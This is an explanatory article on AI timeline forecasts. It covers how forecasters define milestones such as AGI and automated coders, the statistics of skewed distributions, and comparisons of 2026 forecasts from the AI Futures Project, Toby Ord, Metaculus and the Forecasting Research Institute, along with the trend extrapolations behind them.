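# The shape of AI timeline distributions and what it implies for strategy

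## What is an AI timeline distribution, and what is its shape?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, companies, funders and governments use these forecasts to decide what to work on and how soon they need to be ready. In conversation, people usually give a timeline as a single year. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years has "short" timelines, and someone who expects it to take a decade or more has "long" ones.

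Few forecasters, however, put all their probability on a single year. They spread it over many, with some on next year, some on 2035, some on 2060 and perhaps some on never. This spread is a timeline distribution. Its shape is where the probability is concentrated, how far it extends and in which direction. Two forecasters can name the same year and still disagree about how likely much earlier or later years are, which a planner would want to know.

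### A date for what?

A timeline forecast has to specify a milestone, but the milestones in this field have no clear boundaries. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from below, but the haze thickens so gradually as they climb that they can't identify the step at which they enter it. The haze later thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the cloud. The idea of the cloud was still useful, because it led them to pack cameras and rope themselves together. It helped most when they were planning the route on the ground and least when they were in the mist.

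Ord thinks the mist has begun, meaning that it is now debatable whether AGI has arrived. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems count as AGI, though Ord would set the bar somewhat higher.

Forecasts of AGI are hard to grade when nobody defines the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), discusses an example from the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The review ends with nine predictions for the coming year, and Benaich publicly grades the previous year's predictions. Of the last ten, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. The final prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition attached.

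Other forecasters do define their terms, though not in the same way:

- Transformative AI, in Ord's usage, is AI capable enough to change civilisation. It could take over from humanity if its goals were bad ones, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress.
- AGI has a two-part test in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. A system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.
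- An automated coder, for Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The same three forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, also date "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

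The choice of milestone can move the date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. These answers seem inconsistent, since an occupation consists of tasks, and respondents evidently pictured the two milestones differently. A gap between one person's dates can be more reasonable, because AI can surpass human experts some years before it takes over all the work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the economist Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

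A forecast may also be conditional. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Someone who expects regulation to slow progress would therefore expect later dates.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* wanted forecasts to use measurable milestones, because people will argue for years over whether an AI "could take over". Ord replied that a measurable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, still leaves forecasters to estimate how its date relates to the deadline for solving the problem of controlling AI, which is the date that matters. Such a milestone also draws attention to the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay human for reasons of legal responsibility. Measurable milestones are necessary for checking a forecaster's record, but anyone making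 plans still needs to estimate the deadline, even though it is fuzzy.

### The vocabulary

Draw the dates along a horizontal axis. The *density* is a curve above that axis whose height shows how thickly the probability lies at each date; the area under it between two dates is the chance of arrival between them. The *cumulative probability* at a date is all the area up to that point, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. One minus the cumulative probability is the *survival probability*, the chance that it has not. (The term comes from medical statistics, where the event still to come is a patient's death.)

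The *mode* is the date where the probability density peaks, roughly the most likely single year. The *median* is the date by which there is a 50% chance of arrival. The *80% interval* runs from the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which there is a 90% chance, so a forecaster should expect arrival to fall outside it one time in five.

A distribution has *right skew* when its late tail is longer than its early one. Nearly all AI timelines have it, because the milestone cannot arrive before today and there is no limit to how late it may come. The AI Futures Project adds a reason from its own model, in which computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress remains spans more calendar years.

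In a right-skewed distribution the mode comes before the median, and confusing the two has led to misleading press coverage. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. When the group released a new forecasting model, *The Washington Post* compared the old mode with Daniel Kokotajlo's new medians. *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the old mode with the date the model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulated dates. The AI Futures Project corrected these comparisons in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from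 the old mode made the shift look larger.

The distinction also matters for judging forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and notes that the scenario was a modal forecast. A forecaster with a right-skewed distribution should expect events to move more slowly than in the modal scenario, because more than half the probability lies after the mode.

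The *yearly chance of arrival*, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that the milestone comes in a given year if it has not come before. It equals the unconditional probability of arrival in that year divided by the survival probability at the start of the year. It can be high even in years when the density is low. For example, a forecaster may put very little probability on arrival in 2045 because they think AI will most likely be here by then, and still think that if it has not arrived by the start of 2045, the chance for that year is one in three.

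The *mean* is the average of all the dates, weighted by their probabilities, and it often does not exist. If a forecaster gives even 1% to "never", there is no date to multiply by that 1%, and treating "never" as infinitely far off makes the whole average infinite. The median exists as long as the chance that AI ever arrives exceeds 50%, and the upper end of the 80% interval exists only if that chance is at least 90%.

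In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which leaves a 20% chance that they won't. The much-quoted median of 2050 and the 75% chance by 2065 apply only if they do. A forecaster who held all of these numbers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% between those years, and the 80% interval would have no upper end this century.

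### Three shapes

A *concentrated* forecast has most of its probability within a few years. The density is a narrow hump, and the survival probability stays near one, then drops steeply to near zero. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described something like this in February 2025 when he said that powerful AI would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

A *broad and right-skewed* forecast gives meaningful probability both to the next few years and to dates decades away. Its survival probability starts to fall immediately but takes a long time to approach zero. Ord's forecast is of this kind. Its median is 2038, but Ord said in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

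The remaining shape has an *early peak followed by a long tail*. The yearly chance of arrival is high for a while and then drops, as it might if the money and computing power behind AI stopped growing so fast around 2030. Suppose the yearly chance is 12.5% for five years and 2% in every year after that. There is then a 49% chance of arrival within the first five years, and the median falls early in the seventh. But if AI hasn't arrived by the end of those five years, the chance of arrival doesn't reach 50% for another 34 years.

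Forecasters often want a standard formula for such curves. The forum thread *What’s a good probability distribution family (e.g. “log-normal”) to use for AGI* contains several suggestions. One commenter called the lognormal a good first guess, though its tails are probably too thin at both ends, and guessed that even the best custom-built forecast would give the true date only two to four times as much probability as a simple formula would (a gain of one or two bits). Another preferred a mixture of lognormals, which can produce the early peak and long tail that a single lognormal fits badly.

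### Two forecasts with the same median

In a lognormal distribution, the natural logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its two parameters are the median wait and the log-spread, which is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Moving one log-spread from the median multiplies or divides the wait by a fixed factor, rather than adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. That factor is about 1.5 for a log-spread of 0.4 and about 3.7 for a log-spread of 1.3.

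Here is an invented example. At the end of 2026 two forecasters each publish a lognormal forecast for transformative AI. Both have a median of six years, the end of 2032. The concentrated forecast has a log-spread of 0.4 and the broad one 1.3. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then

Φ( ln(*t*/6) / log-spread ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For two years, ln(2/6) is −1.10. Dividing by 0.4 puts two years at 2.75 standard deviations below the median, which happens 0.3% of the time. Dividing by 1.3 puts it only 0.85 below, which happens 20% of the time.

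| | Concentrated forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Log-spread | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mode | 5.1 years (early 2032) | 1.1 years (early 2028) |
| Median | 6 years (end of 2032) | 6 years (end of 2032) |
| Mean | 6.5 years | 14 years |
| 80% interval | 3.6 to 10 years | 1.1 to 32 years |
| Chance of arrival within two years | 0.3% | 20% |
| Chance of arrival during 2032 | 18% | 6% |
| Chance of arrival after twenty years | 0.1% | 18% |

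Neither forecaster assigns any probability to "never", so both forecasts have a mean, and the two means are more than seven years apart. Under the broad forecast, the yearly chance of arrival is about 8% in 2027, rises to 13% in 2028, and then declines slowly, to 10% in 2032 and 5% in 2047. Under the concentrated forecast, it is almost zero in 2027 and 26% in 2032.

If both forecasters told a newspaper "2032", they would be reporting their forecasts correctly, but readers wouldn't learn that they disagree roughly sixty-fold about the chance of arrival in the next two years. Readers could also take the date more narrowly than either forecaster means it. Ord remarks that almost everyone would take a forecast of "4 years" to mean something like three to five. Read the same way, "six years" means five to seven, but the chance of arrival in that window is 33% under the concentrated forecast and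 10% under the broad one. If the broad forecaster gave the mode to one reporter and the median to the next, the date would seem to slip by almost five years even though the forecast hadn't changed.

Giving only the median year also misleads people after that year has passed. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2033. Ord worries that the public will then dismiss the forecasters who named that year, even though each had given this outcome a 50% chance. The concentrated forecaster's new median would be about two years away, while the broad forecaster's would be more than eight years away.

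Quoting a few more numbers fixes most of this problem. One reader of Ord's essay proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for admitted students' test scores. The concentrated forecast becomes 4.6, 6 and 7.9 years and the broad one 2.5, 6 and 14, which makes the difference clear. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends two points in place of the median, and describes the researchers' view of full automation as 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues for headlining the 10% date because, with extinction at stake, it is the real deadline for prevention. That date is the middle of 2030 under the concentrated forecast and early 2028 under the broad one. It is useful to someone drafting an emergency treaty, but someone deciding whether to begin a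 ten-year project needs the chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived by the end of 2036, which is 10% under the concentrated forecast and 35% under the broad one.

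## How widely do published forecasts spread?

Published medians for advanced AI run from 2027 to about 2050, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are dating different milestones. Toby Ord and Eli Lifland each give an 80% interval wider than that entire range.

### The newest forecasts

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead each published a full distribution for the automated coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they and their co-authors moved to earlier dates (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of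 arriving before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, which measures what AI models can do. The report estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, forecasts when AI research will be fully automated, meaning that an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he recently moved his forecast earlier because AI models could handle far longer software tasks than he had expected, provided the results are easy to check. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of the post, puts the probability at roughly one in four within two and a half years of spring 2026 and one in two within five years.

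Two of the forecasts pool many people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts and "superforecasters". Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has drawn nearly 2,000 responses to its AGI question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports the Metaculus forecast as of February 2026.

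| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Median | 80% interval, or other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 to Apr 2030 |
| Halstead | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2050 |
| Lifland | Aug 2026 | Automated coder | Jan 2030 | Jun 2027 to Oct 2070 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | – |
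| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Early 2031 | 19% by end of 2027, 30% by end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | Feb 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years (about 2029 to 2126) |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | – |
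| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |

Erdil's median comes from the November podcast with Kokotajlo. In the episode notes, Patel puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at roughly 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. (In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next.) In the transcript, Erdil gives a lower figure for a longer period, 10–20% over the next three years. That figure also covers a narrower event, a "software-only singularity", in which AIs make enormous progress on AI research with a fixed pool of computing power.

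The "over 50%" figure for Kokotajlo is Erdil's description of his view in the opening exchange. Kokotajlo himself says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that if it happens, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. The product of two probabilities slightly above 50% can be below 50%. But Kokotajlo also allows for automation in 2028, which raises the total probability for the period before 2029, so the figure in the notes is a plausible summary of his view.

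### A short timeline with a long tail

Kokotajlo is probably the best-known advocate of short timelines, and people associate him with 2027. In the essay for Forethought, Ord examined the distribution Kokotajlo was then publishing for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

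Ord then divided the distribution by US presidential term. It gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance in the next and 13% in the one after that. The remaining 24% lay beyond January 2037. Because the median fell in 2030, at least 22 of the 35 percentage points for the next term had to fall in its first two years.

These figures also imply that if the milestone has not been reached before the next term, the chance of it arriving during that term is 49% (35 out of the remaining 72). If it still has not arrived by the following term, the chance for that term is 35% (13 out of 37). So Kokotajlo expected the danger to be greatest around 2030, and thought that if such AI did not arrive in those years, it might well not arrive for a good while longer.

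A government that planned only for the most likely term would have prepared for an outcome with a 35% chance. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the chart and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, because it could be next year or six terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord thinks this conclusion gives the chart too little credit but is much better than "4 years".

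By August 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder was no longer broad, with an 80% interval of a little over three years. The automated coder is an easier milestone, so some narrowing is natural, but Kokotajlo had also become more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same date. Lifland's median was only about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but Lifland's 80% interval ran to 2070.

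### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within a forecast

The three August forecasts share a publication date, a computer model and a milestone, the automated coder. The three colleagues who made them nearly agree on how soon it could arrive but differ widely on how late. Their 10% dates fall within five months of each other, their medians span 26 months, and their 90% dates span about 40 years, from April 2030 to October 2070.

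A standard result in statistics makes the comparison exact. If a reader gives the three forecasts equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast is the average variance within each forecast plus the variance between their centres. Fitting a lognormal to each 80% interval gives a log-spread of about 0.85 for Kokotajlo and a little over 1.5 for each of the other two. On the logarithmic scale,

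total variance = 1.86 (within forecasts) + 0.17 (between them) ≈ 2.03.

Disagreement among the three forecasters accounts for less than a tenth of the total variance. Learning which of them had the best judgement would, on average, leave more than nine-tenths of the variance in place.

Much of the difference in the tails comes from how far each forecaster trusts the model. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, this felt too confident to Halstead, who cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which moved the 90% date from around 2035 to 2050. Lifland also moved the model's forecast later, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The far end of an 80% interval can depend on a judgement like these, worth about ten percentage points of probability, so it deserves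 less trust than its precise month suggests.

A single input can matter as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the AI Futures Project's earlier model because one parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of task that AIs can handle grows faster than exponentially. It suggested that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range. The project gave such estimates the most weight in its August forecasts.

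Outside this group the disagreement is larger, but the forecasts still overlap. Ord reproduces a 2023 chart in which Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and covered many of the same years. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. In the November podcast, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their odds on an early intelligence explosion did not differ hugely, and that civilisation needs a plan in either case.

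Individual forecasters also revise their own estimates within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the update claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked the numbers, found they were closer to Lifland, and admitted that their own views were not very stable.

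In their November revision, Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, but it could also mean that the August forecasts were too narrow on the early side, despite their long late tails.

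### Different milestones

Even for a single forecaster, the probability depends heavily on the milestone. Greenblatt estimates a 27% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, compared with 19% for fully automated AI research and 12% for top-expert-dominating AI.

Forecasters also disagree about the gaps between milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually argue that getting from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything will be slow, because AI companies will have to collect data in fields where it is scarce. They can therefore accept an early date for the superhuman AI researcher and a late one for top-expert-dominating AI.

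Other forecasts date different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that a "timeline" might refer to, including the first system with some ability, the first effect on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Ord quotes an earlier Patel median of 2032, but that was for AI that learns on the job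 as easily as a human does, so the two dates do not show how much Patel's forecast has changed.

The 2033 Metaculus median could be too late or too early as an estimate for transformative AI in Ord's sense. The milestone requires general robotic ability, which lags behind the rest of AI, so it could be met years after AI can do most remote work. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight, so 80,000 Hours points out that a system could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters may also be unusually keen on AI.

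### What will the panel agree on?

For the LEAP question, panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute can settle this by polling the panel, without ruling on whether AGI exists. But the panel may not agree until long after AGI arrives. A panellist who expects a qualifying system in 2035, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2040.

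The institute's test for AGI covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, but a footnote in its article describes the milestone as outperforming "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". AI could meet these two standards years apart.

An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. It reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win the election. A panellist who was 51% sure that three in ten colleagues would choose "slow" and one who was 99% sure would both have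 answered 30%. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its results.

Critics also disliked the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one had AI doing about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and panellists had no option for slower progress. One of the researchers answered that panellists were choosing the *best* match, so "slow" also included anything slower.

The eighth wave avoids the first of these faults by asking for a probability outright. The gap between arrival and agreement remains, and answers to another question in the same wave suggest that this gap, or at least the definition, matters. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match or exceed agriculture's. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25%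 of 80%). The comparison is rough, because it sets an average against medians and because AI could rival agriculture without mastering every desk job. Still, the 35% is a better starting point than the headline year of 2050 for anyone who wants the panel's view of *transformative* AI.

### With or without a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's no-slowdown condition applies to all its forecasts in the table, but the project adopted it only in August 2026. Its earlier supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Some of the change in its medians over the years may therefore come from a change in the question. Christiano's one in three is also conditional on no slowdown. The LEAP and Metaculus questions set no such condition, so their forecasters should be allowing for regulation, treaties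 and voluntary pauses.

To see what difference this makes, take Kokotajlo's August forecast and suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays the automated coder by ten years. (Both numbers are invented.) If *F*(*t*) is the chance of arrival within *t* years at full speed, the overall chance becomes

0.7 × *F*(*t*) + 0.3 × *F*(*t* − 10).

The 10% date barely moves, from January to February 2027, and the median slips nine months to August 2028. The 90% date moves from April 2030 to mid-2038, which widens the interval between the 10% and 90% dates from just over three years to more than eleven. The probability density now has two peaks, one for each case. Possible slowdowns have little effect on the early end of a forecast because there is hardly time for one to take hold, but they can make the late end much later.

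The same person can therefore hold a concentrated conditional forecast and a broad unconditional one at the same time. The conditional forecast is relevant to deciding whether to press for a slowdown, since it describes what happens without one, while the unconditional forecast is relevant to planning a project that needs a decade. Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for a pause, and if AI companies do pause in 2027, nobody will be able to check whether the superhuman AI researcher would otherwise have arrived that year.

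## What evidence supports a concentrated forecast?

Forecasters who expect advanced AI within a narrow span of years usually get there by extending a trend. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every *d* months and still has to grow by a factor of *G*, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*G*) months.

Extrapolating an exponential trend gives a narrow range of dates only if the doubling time stays stable and the forecaster knows which level of the measure counts as arrival. If that level is twice as high as expected, arrival comes only one doubling time later, but if the doubling time is twice as long as expected, the whole wait doubles.

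### The speed-up of programmers

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts draw mainly on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is the gain, which is uplift minus one. The simplest version of the method in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that this gain grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

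Kokotajlo's median guesses for the three inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months at five months each. Starting from mid-August 2026, these guesses imply that the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

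None of the three inputs is easy to measure. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo took roughly 1.04x as the lowest credible value, based on a METR experiment that found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. That result is probably too low, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment lost many of the people who gain most from using it. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x, but it covered all AI research labour, where the uplift is presumably lower than in coding.

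The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sense that the growth is slower.

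Staff may well overstate the gain, but if they do so by the same proportion every time, the estimated doubling time is still right and only the starting level is wrong. The surveys have other weaknesses, though. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging such things. Most of the evidence for the doubling time comes from the surveys, so rejecting them as a guide to today's uplift means losing that evidence too.

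Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | Nov 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | Sep 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | Apr 2030 |
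| 32x needed for an automated coder | 5.0 | 25 months | Sep 2028 |

In the fifth row, cutting the present gain to a twenty-fifth of Kokotajlo's estimate delays the automated coder by less than two years. This is the best argument for a concentrated forecast, because when growth is fast and exponential, even large disagreements about where AI stands today lead to only modest disagreements about dates.

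Suppose all three inputs are uncertain, with invented 80% intervals of 3.5 to 7 months for the doubling time, 0.4 to 2.5 for the present gain, and 9.5 to 38 for the gain needed. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the wait has an 80% interval of about 12 to 34 months. That is a log-spread of 0.4, the same as in the concentrated forecast of the opening example. If the errors all push the wait in the same direction, the interval is 7 to 46 months.

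The errors could easily go in the same direction. A forecaster who distrusts what staff say about AI will tend to choose a low present uplift and slow growth, and an enthusiast will do the reverse. Kokotajlo's published interval, January 2027 to April 2030, runs from about 5 to 44 months after the forecast, so it is nearly as wide as it would be if all the errors went in the same direction.

Kokotajlo's published median is November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full AI Futures Model, the doubling time can shrink as AI takes over more kinds of coding task and begins to speed up AI research. The model also allows for changes in how fast computing power and research staff grow.

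### Task length and revenue

Before August the project relied on METR's *time horizons*. METR gives AI models tasks, records how long each task takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Unlike uplift, time horizons can be measured without asking anyone for an opinion.

However, the horizon's doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate was four months. Ten doublings, enough to turn a one-hour horizon into six months of full-time work, would take almost six years at 210 days per doubling and a little over three years at four months per doubling.

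The endpoint of the trend is even less certain. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to handle before a company would give up its human programmers, and the forecasters doubt that any finite length is the right answer. An AI that never got stuck would have an infinite horizon, so the trend may steepen as AI approaches that point, though people disagree strongly about how much. In the spring, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast date for the automated coder about six months earlier.

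The project's third method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

Revenue is a public sign that customers find AI useful, but it also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Its growth rate has also changed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration occurred because OpenAI was growing three- to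 fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. The AI Futures forecasters expected Anthropic to slow down and used five- to sevenfold growth as their median. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the revenue that marks an automated coder shifts the forecast date by 15 months.

They gave uplift the most weight because they think they know its finishing level better. Its growth also looks closer to a plain exponential than the growth of time horizons does, so the forecast depends less on how sharply the curve bends. However, its starting level is the hardest of the three to measure.

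### Are the methods independent?

The near-agreement of the three methods impressed Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance.

The agreement between the methods deserves less confidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Averaging three equally reliable estimates cuts the typical error by 42% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

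There are good reasons to expect a high correlation between the three methods. One person, who had been publishing forecasts for years, chose all the inputs. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling on uplift inputs. Kokotajlo's decision about Opus 4.6 shows how inputs could shift together even if nobody had seen the results, since a forecaster impressed by a new model may lower the finishing level for task length and raise the estimate of present uplift in the same month. All three methods also feed into one model of computing power and research progress, so a mistake in that model would affect every date.

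The agreement among task length, revenue and uplift is still some evidence for a concentrated forecast. Task length is measured with tests, revenue comes from customers, and uplift is estimated mostly from staff surveys, so the three could have pointed to different decades.

Kokotajlo could also check how the predictions in *AI 2027* had fared. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the measurable predictions with events and expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. Their February estimate was about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. By August, with more data, the estimated range was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%,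 it would arrive in early 2028.

The scenario has done well for something so detailed, but the grade combines measures that differ greatly in importance. AI companies' revenue has exceeded the prediction, while uplift was only 17% of its predicted level by the February estimate. Part of that shortfall arose because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Even so, uplift is the measure they now rely on most. The grade also covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI takes over coding, so it can't test the dramatic acceleration described afterwards.

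Halstead, who had lowered the model's probabilities, listed several factors that it leaves out, some of which pointed to earlier dates. Early results from a research group called P-Zero suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at choosing promising experiments, at least where the answers can be checked, and Halstead expected more investment in computing than the model's December data implied. But shortcomings in AI's judgement and trustworthiness might hold coding back even as technical skill rises. There could also be problems nobody had thought of, and Halstead thought that these, on balance, called for a later date.

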